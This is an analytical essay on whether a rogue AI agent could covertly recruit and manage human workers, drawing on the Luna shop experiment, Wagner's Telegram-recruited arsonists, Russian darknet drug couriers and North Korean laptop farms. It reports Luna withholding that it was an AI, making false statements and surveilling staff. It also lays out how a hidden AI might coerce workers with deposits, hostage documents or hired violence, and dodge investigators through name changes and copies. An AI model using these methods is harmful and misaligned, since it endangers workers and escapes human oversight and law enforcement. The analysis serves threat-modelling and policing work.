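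Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* retells how Reece Rogers, a Wired reporter, offered himself for hire in February. Rogers asked for $20 an hour, then $5, and heard from no one. He applied for a $10 job listening to a podcast and posting about it, and got no reply. Then an agent almost immediately accepted him for a $110 job delivering flowers to the AI company Anthropic. Rogers realised it was a marketing stunt for another company and stopped answering. The agent sent him ten messages within a day, sometimes half an hour apart, and then wrote to his work email. A third job, putting up flyers, also fell through, and he earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*.

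Wilkins concludes that AI agents are not capable of acting as middlemen, which is a lot to infer from one reporter's two days on a new website. The flower delivery does show that an agent could select a worker within minutes and chase him persistently. But it had no other leverage over a worker who had lost interest, because it had not paid him and he expected no further work from it.

### An AI with staff

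Andon Labs, which studies how AI agents fail, has given an agent called Luna a much fairer chance to manage people. The company took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

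Two AI agents have hired workers without needing a marketplace designed for AI. Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Felix Johnson, one of the people it hired, told NBC News that he had found the job through the advertisement. An agent at a café run by Andon Labs recruited a barista in much the same way, screening the CVs and conducting the interviews itself, according to Fortune (2026).

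Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that mentioning this in an advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Some people may therefore have applied, or even been interviewed, without realising that Luna was an AI. Luna may also have been right that disclosure would deter applicants, in which case RentAHuman's users are unusually willing to work for an AI.

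Managing people went less well. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. The agent issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to look up its rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

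The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and had to email every employee to ask if someone could come in. It tried to hire a painter for the shopfront and chose one in Afghanistan, apparently because the location menu was alphabetical. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) adds that Luna made false statements about its actions and monitored its employees. By the time of the dismissal, the shop had not yet made a profit.

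Luna was offline when two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something in June. The employee on duty could not sell them anything because nobody had authorised staff to take payment. Luna was a hub in the sense used earlier, and staff could not take over when it failed. A hidden AI that gave each worker only the knowledge needed for one task would have the same weakness by design.

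Luna also had help that a rogue agent would lack. Andon Labs formally employs the staff, guarantees their pay and steps in when something goes wrong. An employee who doubted Luna could call a human. The shop shows that people will take instructions from an AI when a company backs it, but not what they would do without one. On the other hand, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer among the strongest models. It lost a rota and forgot a policy, but a newer model or an ordinary calendar program might prevent both of these record-keeping failures.

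Poor judgement about people may be harder to fix. Andon Labs had earlier worked with Anthropic on a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom, run by an agent called Claudius. Staff talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. A second version, with a better model and tools, largely stopped losing money, but Anthropic still found it worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. An agent that is easily fooled by impostors would have trouble telling a recruit from an undercover police officer.

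### Strangers hired over Telegram

Criminals and spies have recruited people remotely for years without AI. Russia has used Telegram to hire saboteurs in Europe, and the sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) describe one case in detail. On the night of 20 March 2024, a group of young men set fire to an east London warehouse that two companies used to send goods, including satellite equipment, to Ukraine. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage and took 60 firefighters to put out.

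The organiser was Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer from Leicester. In June 2023 he joined a Telegram channel associated with the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation that the Russian state was then bringing under its direct control. He went on to deal with two accounts, Privet Bot and Lucky Strike. A pro-Wagner channel with more than 500,000 subscribers had published at least eight advertisements inviting people in Europe to contact Privet Bot. CNN, which reviewed hundreds of messages from the trial, reports that Earl had his first target within days of contacting the account.

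Despite the name, nothing in the judge's account suggests that Privet Bot was software. But Earl never met whoever was behind it. He accepted the work without being able to tell whether he was writing to an officer in Moscow, a hired recruiter or a machine. An AI that could keep up the same conversation could probably have recruited him too.

Once the job reached London, it passed mostly between people who knew each other, as Erickson's work on secret groups would predict. Earl offered it to a contact in Croydon, Jake Reeves, who brought in Nii Mensah, a friend from college. Mensah invited Ugnius Asmena and Jakeem Rose, who lived near him. Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother. The Russian recruiters needed to find only one man who could find another with friends, rather than a whole arson crew.

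This made the recruiters' work easier but left them with little control over who knew what. Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena did not learn the purpose of the fire until afterwards. But Earl had sent part of the warehouse's postcode to Ashton Evans, a drug dealer in south Wales, three days before the attack. Reeves later boasted to a friend that he had contact with someone offering jobs for Wagner.

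The recruits were easy to tempt but did the job poorly. All six defendants were between 19 and 22. Mensah was off work with an injured leg, and Asmena was effectively homeless. Security cameras filmed Mensah and Rose at the warehouse, where Rose dropped a large knife. Mensah filmed the fire on his phone and streamed it to Earl. The judge called the offence unsophisticated. The Russian side criticised how the group had done the job and apparently refused to pay the full fee. Mensah said that Reeves had offered him £20,000, but there is no evidence that he received it. Privet Bot told Earl that it would have to approve the time and place of the next fire in advance.

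Police arrested Earl three weeks after the attack, Reeves and Mensah the following week, Evans in May, and Rose and Asmena in August. Before their arrests, Earl and Reeves had been planning to kidnap a Russian dissident and attack his restaurant and wine shop in Mayfair. The judge sentenced Earl to 17 years and Reeves to 12, Tobin reported for Reuters. Mensah, Rose and Asmena received between eight and ten years, including a year on licence. A jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement.

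Nobody from the Russian side stood trial, and the judge remarked that no Russian had crossed a border or risked capture. In the terms used earlier, the cutouts were disposable, and losing them did not lead police to the people behind the two accounts. But the court found, partly from Earl's messages, that Wagner had commissioned the attack and that it served the Russian state, so Russia lost its deniability, at least in a British court.

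One trial is weak evidence of how often this kind of recruitment succeeds. Ten days after the London fire, someone set fire to a warehouse in Spain that belonged to one of the same companies. Recruits who make fewer mistakes are less likely to end up in court, so trials probably make remote recruits look less competent than they are.

How much incompetence a principal can tolerate depends on the job. Wagner wanted a warehouse set on fire, and its recruits managed that. An AI agent that needed people to rent a room, collect equipment, install it and keep it running would need every step to work. If each of ten steps had an 80 per cent chance of success, all ten would succeed only about one time in nine. The agent could hire someone else whenever a step failed, but each new hire would give the police another chance to notice.

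If only one hire in four does the job, 1,000 completed tasks take about 4,000 hires. With the same illustrative values of *p* and *q* as before, the chance of no lead falls from 82 per cent to 45 per cent. This assumes that a failed hire is as likely to expose the principal as a successful one. Someone who never turns up probably leaves investigators less to find than a successful hire does, but someone who gets scared and hands over the messages leaves them more.

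## How a faceless employer keeps its workers honest

A courier who collects a master stash is alone with goods worth weeks of pay, and may never have met anyone from the shop. If he keeps the goods, the shop cannot sue him or go to the police, and it may not be sure that he stole anything. When a buyer finds nothing at the spot, the courier may never have hidden the package, but the magnet holding it may also have fallen off, the police may have got there first, or the buyer may be lying. Thieves known as seagulls also follow couriers from drop to drop and empty the hiding places.

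A rogue AI agent that sent a stranger to collect an expensive piece of equipment would have the same problem. It could report a theft, but that would invite questions about who owned the equipment.

### When stealing pays

The prices that Daly and Shortis report allow a rough estimate of what a worker could gain by stealing a master stash. A stash typically weighs 100 to 200 grams, and mephedrone sells for as little as 2,300 rubles a gram in major cities, which makes the stash worth 230,000 to 460,000 rubles at that price. This is an upper bound for a thief in one of those cities, because he would have to sell every gram at the full retail price without a shop behind him. At the wholesale price of 700,000 rubles a kilo, he would get 70,000 to 140,000 rubles.

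By stealing, he gives up his future wages. The former courier quoted earlier made about 50,000 rubles a week. Suppose that *d* is the chance that a courier who has the job this week will still have it next week. He can then expect 50,000 × *d* next week, 50,000 × *d*² the week after, and so on. The total is

50,000 × *d* / (1 − *d*)

| Chance of keeping the job each week (*d*) | Expected future pay (rubles) | Compared with the stash |
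|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 950,000 | About twice the retail value of 200 grams |
| 0.9 | 450,000 | Just under the retail value of 200 grams |
| 0.8 | 200,000 | Less than the retail value of 100 grams |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | Less than the wholesale value of 100 grams |

High turnover therefore weakens the motive to stay honest, because couriers whom a shop treats as disposable have less to lose by robbing it. The effect is the same whether they expect to lose the job through arrest, exhaustion or replacement by someone cheaper.

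The owner with 40 couriers had only one left from a year earlier. If he had also employed 40 then, and they left at a steady rate, *d* was about 0.93 and a courier's future pay was worth some 680,000 rubles. On these figures, even a shop that lost nearly all its couriers within a year paid enough that a courier would lose more than he gained by stealing.

That probably overstates what a courier loses by stealing. A thief can take another job, so he loses only the difference between a courier's pay and what he could earn elsewhere. Since couriers made a little more than double the average wage, the difference was roughly 25,000 rubles a week, which halves the value of the job to about 340,000 rubles. New recruits probably left sooner than average. Some couriers had debts or a drug habit and may have cared much more about this week's money than next month's. A thief could also apply to another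 shop under a new name, although one owner told Daly and Shortis that shops warn each other about unreliable staff.

### Deposits and identity documents

Shops asked most new couriers for a small security deposit, which varied with the location and the type of drug. Carriers and wholesalers, who handled far more stock, had to put down large deposits. In the calculation above, a courier who steals the drugs also loses the deposit. If *d* is 0.8, a deposit of 30,000 rubles would cover the gap between future pay and the retail value of 100 grams. For 200 grams, the deposit would have to be 260,000 rubles, or more than five weeks' pay, which someone who wants the job to pay off a debt couldn't afford.

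An AI could demand a deposit too, but it would need an account to receive the money, and every recruit would leave a payment record before doing any work, even those who then dropped out. Recruits would also have to be willing to pay an unknown employer who might then disappear, and ordinary fraudsters ask for advance payments too. Some applicants on RentAHuman would have reason to be suspicious, because they had apparently already done small jobs without being paid.

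Applicants who could not afford a deposit sent the shop a photograph of their identity documents. Sociologist Diego Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) describes a similar practice among criminals, who sometimes let partners hold compromising information about them as a hostage for their good behaviour. Partners can exchange such information, which gives each a reason to protect the other, but the shop gives its couriers nothing comparable in return.

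An AI could store such documents at almost no cost and threaten to publish them without anyone's help. But the files would also identify its workers to anyone who seized them. One passport photograph would lead investigators to a courier but not to the principal, so it would do little harm. A server holding 500 of them would give investigators 500 potential witnesses, many of whom had been threatened and might be glad to talk. The documents also prove less than they seem to, since an undercover officer can apply under a false identity.

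### Complaints, bonuses and promotion

Shops didn't have to check their couriers' work themselves, because buyers complained when a package was missing. Couriers who drew too many complaints lost money or faced harsher punishment. A courier in Kyrgyzstan, where Russian-style markets have spread, told Daly and Shortis that the shop deducted the cost of missing packages from couriers' wages. The courier also said that people who stayed longer were trusted with more and earned bigger bonuses.

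The best couriers could become wholesalers, who can make as much as 2 million rubles a month, about nine times what the former courier made. Some couriers go on to run their own shops. Even a modest chance of promotion makes the courier's job worth more than the table shows. Shops looked for wholesalers among their trusted couriers, perhaps because these couriers had already passed up smaller thefts and had had time to save for the larger deposit.

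An AI could copy the bonuses easily, but it might have no customers to check the work. If it paid someone to install a machine in a rented room, no customer would report that the machine was missing. The AI could ask for photographs, which would record the place and often the time, or send a second person to look, who would then also know about the room. Promotion also weakens the AI's insulation, because workers who stay longer learn more. A trusted wholesaler knows the suppliers and may have two years of messages from the employer's account, while a courier who leaves after a month has only a month of messages.

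### Hired beatings

Shops also used violence. They hired enforcers, known in Russian as *sportiki* ("sportsmen"), to punish couriers who stole, drew too many complaints or tried to quit. The enforcers found a courier through the documents he had submitted, or the shop sent him to a dead drop where they were waiting. At least one victim died of his injuries. The enforcers filmed the beatings, and some Telegram groups hold as many as 2,000 of these videos, which let shops frighten couriers they had never met.

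This is the shops' most effective answer to a courier who has no savings and doesn't expect to last, because the threat works even when *d* is close to zero. It is also the answer that involves the most people. In 2023, police in Belarus arrested a team of 14 enforcers, aged 17 to 25, who worked for a large online drug shop. The shop's owners had allegedly given them couriers' passport details. In the Russian city of Cheboksary, two young men allegedly set fire to a courier's front door for 10,000 rubles, after writing on it that he should return the stash.

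An AI could order an attack by message, as the shops' owners did. But every enforcer is another person who can describe those orders to the police. If each of the 14 arrests in Belarus had a 2 per cent chance of producing a usable lead, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one lead would have been about 25 per cent. The true figure could be lower because members of one team probably dealt with the same contact, but leads from the victims and the videos would raise it. Detectives are also more likely to investigate a beating than a missing gram.

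Enforcers don't solve the original problem either, because someone has to keep them honest. They can take the fee and do nothing, or accept more money from the courier to leave him alone. A shop with what one owner called "its own division" of enforcers at least deals with the same people repeatedly. An AI that hired a new group each time would have to trust strangers with its workers' names and addresses.

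### What the platform did for buyers

Buyers ran a similar risk because they paid a shop they could not identify for a package they had not seen. Silk Road, the first large Western darknet market, had relied heavily on a shared culture to keep people honest, but that culture was not enough to overcome the effects of anonymity. *A qualitative analysis of the Russian cryptomarket Hydra* (Meylakhs and Saidashev, 2021), based on observations of the site between 2019 and 2021, describes how Hydra relied instead on formal rules for every aspect of its use, with fines for breaking them, and a system that let the parties settle some disputes without a mediator. The site's design also restricted private communication, so buyers relied mostly on what others had written in public.

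Those public comments were more useful than the scores. Goonetilleke and colleagues found that most ratings were close to the maximum, while the written reviews described several aspects of a purchase. Hydra nevertheless required shops to keep more than 90 per cent of their reviews positive, and also to submit their products for laboratory tests, according to The Block's *Exploring Hydra, the post-Soviet black market* (2021).

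New shops could not withdraw any Bitcoin until they had made 50 sales. They also needed a balance of at least $10,000, according to Enterprise Times (2021). These rules gave Hydra a hold over shops, much as deposits gave shops a hold over couriers. At Hydra's median price for mephedrone in 2020, 49 one-gram sales would have brought in only about $1,000, so the minimum balance was a much stronger guarantee than the sales requirement. The limits also hindered investigators who posed as sellers, according to The Block.

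Hydra could do all this because both parties needed it as an intermediary. Gambetta's earlier book *The Sicilian Mafia* (1993) argued that the Mafia's main business was selling protection, including guarantees for deals between people who could not trust each other or rely on the state. Hydra sold a similar guarantee by holding the money and ruling on complaints. Goonetilleke and colleagues suggest that a large, established market has its own incentive to keep sellers honest.

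An AI could use a third party as guarantor instead of acting as one itself. AI Agent Store (2026) advertises a service called Claw Earn, on which AI agents and people can post tasks, place the payment in escrow, review the work and release the money. Payments are in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. This is the seller's own description, so it is evidence that the service is on offer, but not that it handles disputes well.

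Escrow protects a worker against an employer who refuses to pay, and the employer against paying for work that nobody did. It does much less to protect an employer whose goods the worker is holding. If a courier steals $5,000 worth of equipment instead of delivering it for a $50 fee, withholding the fee will not recover the equipment. To cover that loss, the courier would have to put up $5,000 of their own beforehand, which is the deposit problem again. The escrow service would also have a record of both accounts and the task, and might be able to freeze the payment. An AI could avoid that by running its own escrow, but workers would then have to trust it to judge its own disputes.

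### The cost of changing names

A guarantor is only useful if people know its record, so it needs a lasting name, though the name doesn't have to reveal who is behind it. Hydra's shops built up thousands of reviews under invented names while their owners stayed hidden. But everything that made a shop's name valuable also gave investigators evidence. They could link reviews, couriers and payments to one shop even if they didn't know who owned it.

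Changing the name breaks those links and throws away the reputation. When Hydra closed, its former customers could choose among new markets offering much the same service. The Moscow Times (2022) quoted an observer who said that young users did not trust these markets and had moved to Telegram in large numbers. Daly and Shortis report that one of the new markets, Kraken, is believed to be run by former Hydra staff. If so, the staff's experience survived the closure better than the public's trust did. The loss was not permanent, since Kraken and three other markets were thriving by 2024. But they had competed for customers with expensive videos, giant projections on buildings and a bus parked across a Moscow road, and an AI trying to stay hidden could hardly recruit that way.

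The calculation for couriers also applies to their employer. A shop that expects to trade under the same name for years loses future business if it cheats someone. An employer that plans to drop its name after the current job doesn't have that reason to pay the last worker, and a worker who suspects this will ask for the money in advance. An AI that changed identity often to stay hidden would therefore find it harder to hire anyone.

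A rogue AI agent could try to invent a track record. *Trust in Cryptomarkets for Illicit Drugs* (2023) describes how dishonest sellers imitate reliable ones with false accounts and fake praise. It adds that a seller with a genuine record may still cheat later. Software that writes well makes fake reviews easier for everyone to produce, so readers have less reason to believe any review.

An AI might also use a different name in each city. If investigators linked one name to a crime, the others might remain usable. But each name would start without a reputation, and ten employers with a hundred reviews each are less convincing than one with a thousand.

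### Jobs that need less trust

Many jobs avoid the problem because they give the worker nothing to steal. Someone paid $10 to photograph a building might not send the picture, but can't take anything valuable. The worker risks only an hour's effort, and escrow removes most of that risk. An AI whose plan consisted entirely of such errands could change its name as often as it liked and still find workers.

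Keeping workers honest is difficult for the physical tasks an AI would most need them to do, such as collecting a parcel or installing a machine, because the workers usually handle property they could steal. Splitting a delivery into smaller loads reduces what any one person can take, but it also requires more handovers, each of which could be detected.

Of the ways to keep workers honest, close supervision suits an AI best. Human operators have to sleep, and at the mid-sized shop three of them supervised 40 couriers. An AI could read every message as it arrived, compare each photograph with the previous one and notice within minutes that a courier had gone quiet. It might also spot a pattern of small thefts that a tired operator would blame on accidents.

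So far, the evidence that AI agents supervise people well is poor. Luna, the AI shop manager, could watch its staff through security cameras, according to The Next Web, but was slow to act on one employee's lateness. A newer model would probably do better. But supervision only tells an employer that a worker has stolen the goods. A hidden AI could then respond with the methods already described, by stopping the thief's pay, publishing his documents or hiring someone to hurt him. Constant supervision would also add to the messages on the worker's phone.

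### Whether people keep faith with a machine

Most people say they would rather not work for an AI. *From human to machine* (2026) cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults, in which 15 per cent were open to a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor. That share of American adults would still be far more people than any hidden operation could use. Felix Johnson, one of Luna's first two recruits, took the job despite being wary of AI scams, according to Moneywise, but a company was backing his wages.

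How people treat an AI that has trusted them matters more here, and one experiment put people in a position close to the courier's. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, used a game in which the first player can stop, leaving both with 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share, so that both get 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The points were worth small amounts of real money, and each person played once, against either a human or an AI.

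As first players, 78 per cent of Americans trusted an AI and 74 per cent trusted a human. But when the other player had trusted them, only 34 per cent of Americans shared with an AI, compared with 75 per cent with a human. In Japan the figures were 56 and 66 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Americans who took everything from an AI also felt little guilt, averaging 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

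If American couriers behaved like these players, an employer known to be an AI would lose about two in three deliveries, and a human employer one in four. The real figures would surely differ, since the players didn't risk losing future wages or being beaten. The data are also old, as the Japanese participants played in 2021 and the Americans even earlier, before most people had used a capable chatbot.

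Later work suggests that the effect is real but depends on the setting. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), participants cooperated about equally with humans (52 per cent) and AI agents (49 per cent). Of those who refused to cooperate with an AI, 41 per cent were exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate, compared with 30 per cent of those who refused to cooperate with a human. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that people in anonymous groups responded to how the group behaved, not to whether a partner was labelled as an AI. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, still treats lower cooperation with machines as a recurrent finding, but cites experiments in which rewards and punishments narrowed the gap. A hidden AI could offer rewards as easily as anyone, but it would need help to punish people.

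People may also cheat more when they do not know how a machine checks their work. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), 170 students in Germany each drew a numbered card in private and reported the number. One student in each session won €15 times the number they reported, subject to a check by either a person or a simple computer program. Nearly everyone drew a 2. A winner who reported a 6 would get about €60 on average, even allowing for a possible penalty, compared with €30 for truthfully reporting a 2.

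Students who knew the rules of the check cheated about equally whether they faced a program or a person. When the rules were secret, 47 per cent of those facing the program claimed the maximum, compared with 21 per cent of those facing a person. Each group had only about 40 students, and the overall share who cheated did not differ reliably. Still, the result suggests a difficulty for a hidden employer, which would want to keep its methods of checking secret from both dishonest workers and the police.

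An AI manager may be able to pay workers less without demotivating them, which a hidden employer might value. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people made tools in the video game Minecraft while a manager watched, graded them and set their pay. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. One AI manager paid 18 cents, and its workers stayed just as motivated and felt just as fairly treated. A harsher one paid 11 cents, and its workers were less motivated and felt less fairly treated. Like couriers, the workers were mostly young men, but they had nothing to steal and the job lasted about 40 minutes.

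Dong and colleagues think that people react less emotionally to a poor grade from a machine because they see no disrespect in it. A similarly weak emotional reaction could explain why the American players felt so little guilt about taking an AI's money. If so, an AI employer could underpay people and cause less resentment than a human would, but it should expect less loyalty when it entrusted them with something worth keeping.

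The researchers in these experiments told people what they were dealing with. A hidden AI could avoid the second effect by saying nothing about what it is, as Luna did with some applicants, or by claiming to be human. But it would have to keep up the pretence with every worker for as long as it used the same name, and a single worker who found out could tell the others in a review.

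## What an AI gains by having no body to arrest

Suppose a worker does go to the police, and investigators follow the messages all the way back to an AI. With a human principal, the next step would be an arrest, which can serve several purposes at once:

- Deterrence: the fear of prison may stop people from committing the crime at all.
- Incapacitation: someone in a cell has trouble running an operation.
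- Questioning: investigators can ask about money, plans and accomplices.
- Turning the suspect: a person who faces a long sentence may agree to inform on others.
- A public example: a trial shows everyone else what the crime can cost.

An AI can't go to prison, but each of these purposes has some counterpart for software. The counterpart is weakest for deterrence and strongest for questioning.

### Can a threat deter software?

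Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, doubted that the prospect of arrest would deter an AI agent that had turned to cybercrime. "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers," he wrote. That is true of the numbers themselves, but if an agent needs a server and a wallet to achieve its goal, losing them sets it back even if it doesn't mind the loss.

In *'Hard AI Crime'*, the legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) examine how the threat of penalties might influence an AI agent. They consider cases where an agent intentionally does something that would be a crime for a human, and no human intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Their example is a trading program that is told to maximise profit and finds that market manipulation is the most profitable strategy. They propose to set blame aside and treat penalties as losses for the program to weigh. This follows the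 economist Gary Becker, who modelled criminals as comparing expected gains with expected losses. A program built to maximise a number would reason this way, though real criminals often don't.

In the paper's worked example, honest trading is worth 2 units to a trading program. Manipulation is worth 10 if nobody detects it and 8 if someone does, because detection damages the program's reputation. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, manipulation is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6 on average, so the program cheats. A penalty of 100 on detection lowers this to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−92) = −10.4, so the program trades honestly.

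The result depends heavily on the chance of detection. If that chance is *p*, manipulation is worth 10 − 102*p* with the penalty included, which is more than the 2 from honesty whenever *p* is below about 8 per cent. At the earlier illustrative detection rate of 1 per cent, the penalty would have to be almost 800 to make honesty the better choice.

A rogue AI agent also breaks one of the model's assumptions. The program in the example counts only its user's gains and losses, and Nerantzi and Sartor accept that users might pay the penalties. An agent that has left its user's control has no obvious reason to weigh that user's penalties. Someone must also have built the calculation into the agent beforehand, and Nerantzi and Sartor concede that such machines are still rare. Their scheme is better suited to deterring misconduct by a company's trading program than by an agent already outside its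 user's control.

Penalties might work better on agents that own something. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, by the legal researcher Joshua Krook, discusses a proposal to group a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that could sign contracts, spend money and go bankrupt if a court fined it. A rogue agent would be unlikely to join one voluntarily, but if banks and hiring sites refused to deal with unregistered agents, it would have to use someone else's registration, which would give investigators another record to follow.

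Making an example of an AI is harder still. People learn from other people's trials because they can imagine being tried themselves, but a new copy of an AI may know nothing about what happened to the last one. Krook mentions that a platform could make agents read about the punishments of earlier offenders before letting them in, but this would deter only an agent with something to lose. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article, accepts that punishing AI could deter crime and express society's condemnation, but concludes that modest changes to the laws governing people would work better.

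### Stopping every copy

Prison incapacitates people because each person exists only once. Krook points out that if the authorities punish a single running copy of an AI, its user can open a new chat window, and if they punish the whole model, they also punish every copy that did nothing wrong. This is a persuasive argument against punishing AI, which is how he means it. It is less persuasive against withdrawing a dangerous model, since manufacturers that recall a defective car model include the cars that have never crashed.

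The nearest equivalents of imprisonment for an AI agent are deleting its copies, seizing the hardware they run on and freezing their accounts. Suppose investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding any given copy, and finding one doesn't affect their chance of finding another. Their chance of finding every copy is then 59 per cent if there are five and 12 per cent if there are 20. A human principal can't reduce the chance of capture by making copies.

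The AI's position is less secure than those figures suggest. Copies that depend on the same account or server are not independent, because losing it may stop them all. A surviving copy also may not continue the operation. If it is stored on a disk, it does nothing until someone runs it. Even a running copy may have lost the accounts through which its workers knew it, and would then have to win their trust again under a new name.

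Deletion is also more final than prison, and the authorities would not need to convict the AI first. But they would normally need legal authority over the computer it runs on, because that computer belongs to someone who might object.

### A suspect with written records

Investigators who seize a copy of an AI may also get its message logs, its workers' names and the keys to its accounts. They can read these without the AI's cooperation, whereas a human suspect can refuse to answer questions.

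The owner of the mid-sized Hydra shop would have made a poor witness even if he had wanted to help, because he could hardly describe his 40 couriers. An AI managing that many couriers would need a written record of each one, because it would otherwise forget them. If it kept better records than Luna, the AI shop manager, it would be a better employer but would also leave better evidence.

The records may be encrypted or scattered across several companies' machines, so a seizure could yield very little. But some of the companies will have their own copies, and Krook cites the New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for courts ordering the preservation of AI chat logs. The workers' phones may also hold evidence. Krook imagines a message in which an agent tells a worker that its user asked for one thing but it has decided to request another. Such a message could show that the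 user was innocent even if investigators never found the user.

Investigators could also question the AI. Its answers might be false, as a human suspect's might. But if investigators had a working copy and its saved state, they could ask it the same question hundreds of times from the same starting point and compare the answers, which they couldn't do with a person.

After the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, investigators followed a trading program's digital trail to Navinder Sarao. Nerantzi and Sartor describe him as working from his bedroom in his parents' house in Britain. If investigators traced a rogue agent the same way, the trail might end at a rented server, with no human principal to arrest.

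Police might find it easier to turn an AI into an informant than a human suspect. They have to persuade and protect a human informant, who may still betray them. With an AI, control of its accounts could be enough, because workers who have only ever known their employer through messages would not expect to see a face or hear a voice. The Londoners' Russian recruiters benefited from being unseen on Telegram, but anyone who took over their accounts would have had the same advantage.

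### What it can't do in person

An AI cannot accept cash, look inside a parcel or meet a nervous recruit in person. This is less of a disadvantage than it sounds compared with Hydra's shop owners, who delegated nearly all of these tasks. But an owner who suspected his warehouse manager could check the warehouse himself, while an AI would have to send someone and decide whether to believe them.

Even a scheme built on remote work has needed in-person meetings. According to the Justice Department, Kejia Wang, an American who helped North Korean IT workers pose as Americans, travelled to Shenyang and Dandong in China to discuss the scheme with his contacts. He went at least once in 2023, even though video calls were cheap and visiting co-conspirators was risky. An AI whose partners wanted to meet in person for reassurance would have to find someone to go, and that person would know a good deal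 about the operation.

### North Korea's laptop farms

Some human principals are already about as safe from arrest as an AI would be. North Korea, for example, has sent thousands of IT workers around the world to get remote jobs under false or stolen American identities. The United Nations estimates that this brings in up to $600 million a year, according to Fortune (2025).

The scheme needs people in the United States because the employer mails a work laptop to what it believes is the employee's home. Someone at that address keeps the laptop running and online so the real worker can operate it from abroad. A house with many such machines is called a "laptop farm". The host is a cutout in the sense used here because a company that traces its laptop will find it at an American address.

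Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm in Litchfield Park, Arizona. The North Korean workers she helped got jobs at 309 American companies using 68 stolen identities, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). On 24 July 2025, Judge Randolph Moss sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to forfeit about $284,000 that she was due to pay the North Koreans. He also ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help (Fortune, 2025). Her fee was about 1 per cent of the scheme's income.

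Chapman may have been disposable, but losing her exposed the jobs that were paying the organisers, even though they had insulated themselves from arrest. When federal agents searched her home in October 2023, they took more than 90 laptops. She had labelled them with notes naming the company each one belonged to and the identity its user had assumed, so one search let investigators identify dozens of separate jobs. She had also posted 49 laptops and other devices abroad, several to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

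By the time the judge sentenced Chapman, investigators had searched many more homes. On 30 June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. Eight took place in October 2024. The FBI carried out the other 21, in 14 states, between 10 and 17 June 2025 and seized about 137 laptops.

The announcement also included charges against two New Jersey hosts, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang. Their group had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies, bringing in more than $5 million. The two men and at least four other American hosts received at least $696,000, or about 14 per cent of that. In April 2026 a court sentenced the two to 108 and 92 months, HR Dive reported.

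The organisers abroad did much better. Prosecutors in Georgia charged four North Koreans with stealing more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from companies that had hired them. The indictment named all four, and the government was offering up to $5 million for help in disrupting such schemes, but they were still at large when the Justice Department announced the charges. Being abroad kept them free even after they had lost their anonymity.

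The arrests probably did not do serious damage to the scheme as a whole. Investigators seized 29 financial accounts that held only tens of thousands of dollars, while the Massachusetts group had taken in more than $5 million. Over several years, Chapman's farm earned less than 3 per cent of the United Nations' upper estimate for a single year. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* (2025) dates another round of cases to 14 November 2025. Four Americans and a Ukrainian who supplied identities pleaded guilty, and the Justice Department sought more than $15 million in cryptocurrency, which came from North Korean hacking rather than salaries. The figures from these cases cover only what the authorities found, so they don't show how many farms were left.

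The United States tried to deter the hosts because it couldn't deter the organisers. Roman Rozhavsky of the FBI argued that even the North Korean government could not succeed without the help of willing Americans such as Chapman. If he is right, long sentences for hosts should eventually make new ones harder to find, or at least more expensive. Chapman's 1 per cent suggests that she didn't charge for the risk of eight years in prison. The same strategy would work against an AI's human helpers, because they can also be found and arrested.

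As a state, North Korea has territory where American police cannot operate, a protection that an AI lacks. An AI's hardware is always in some country, and if that country cooperates with investigators, they may reach the AI more easily than they can reach a programmer in Pyongyang.

### Innocent helpers and the gap in responsibility

Chapman said she had helped the North Koreans unwittingly, but she pleaded guilty, and she had forged payroll cheques in the names of people whose identities the workers had stolen. A host who sincerely believed she was storing laptops for an honest company would instead have been what English law calls an *innocent agent*, someone whom another person uses to commit a crime without their knowing it.

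The classic case is *Saunders and Archer*. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, although his wife had handed over the apple. The law treated her almost as his instrument and placed the blame on the person who knew about the poison.

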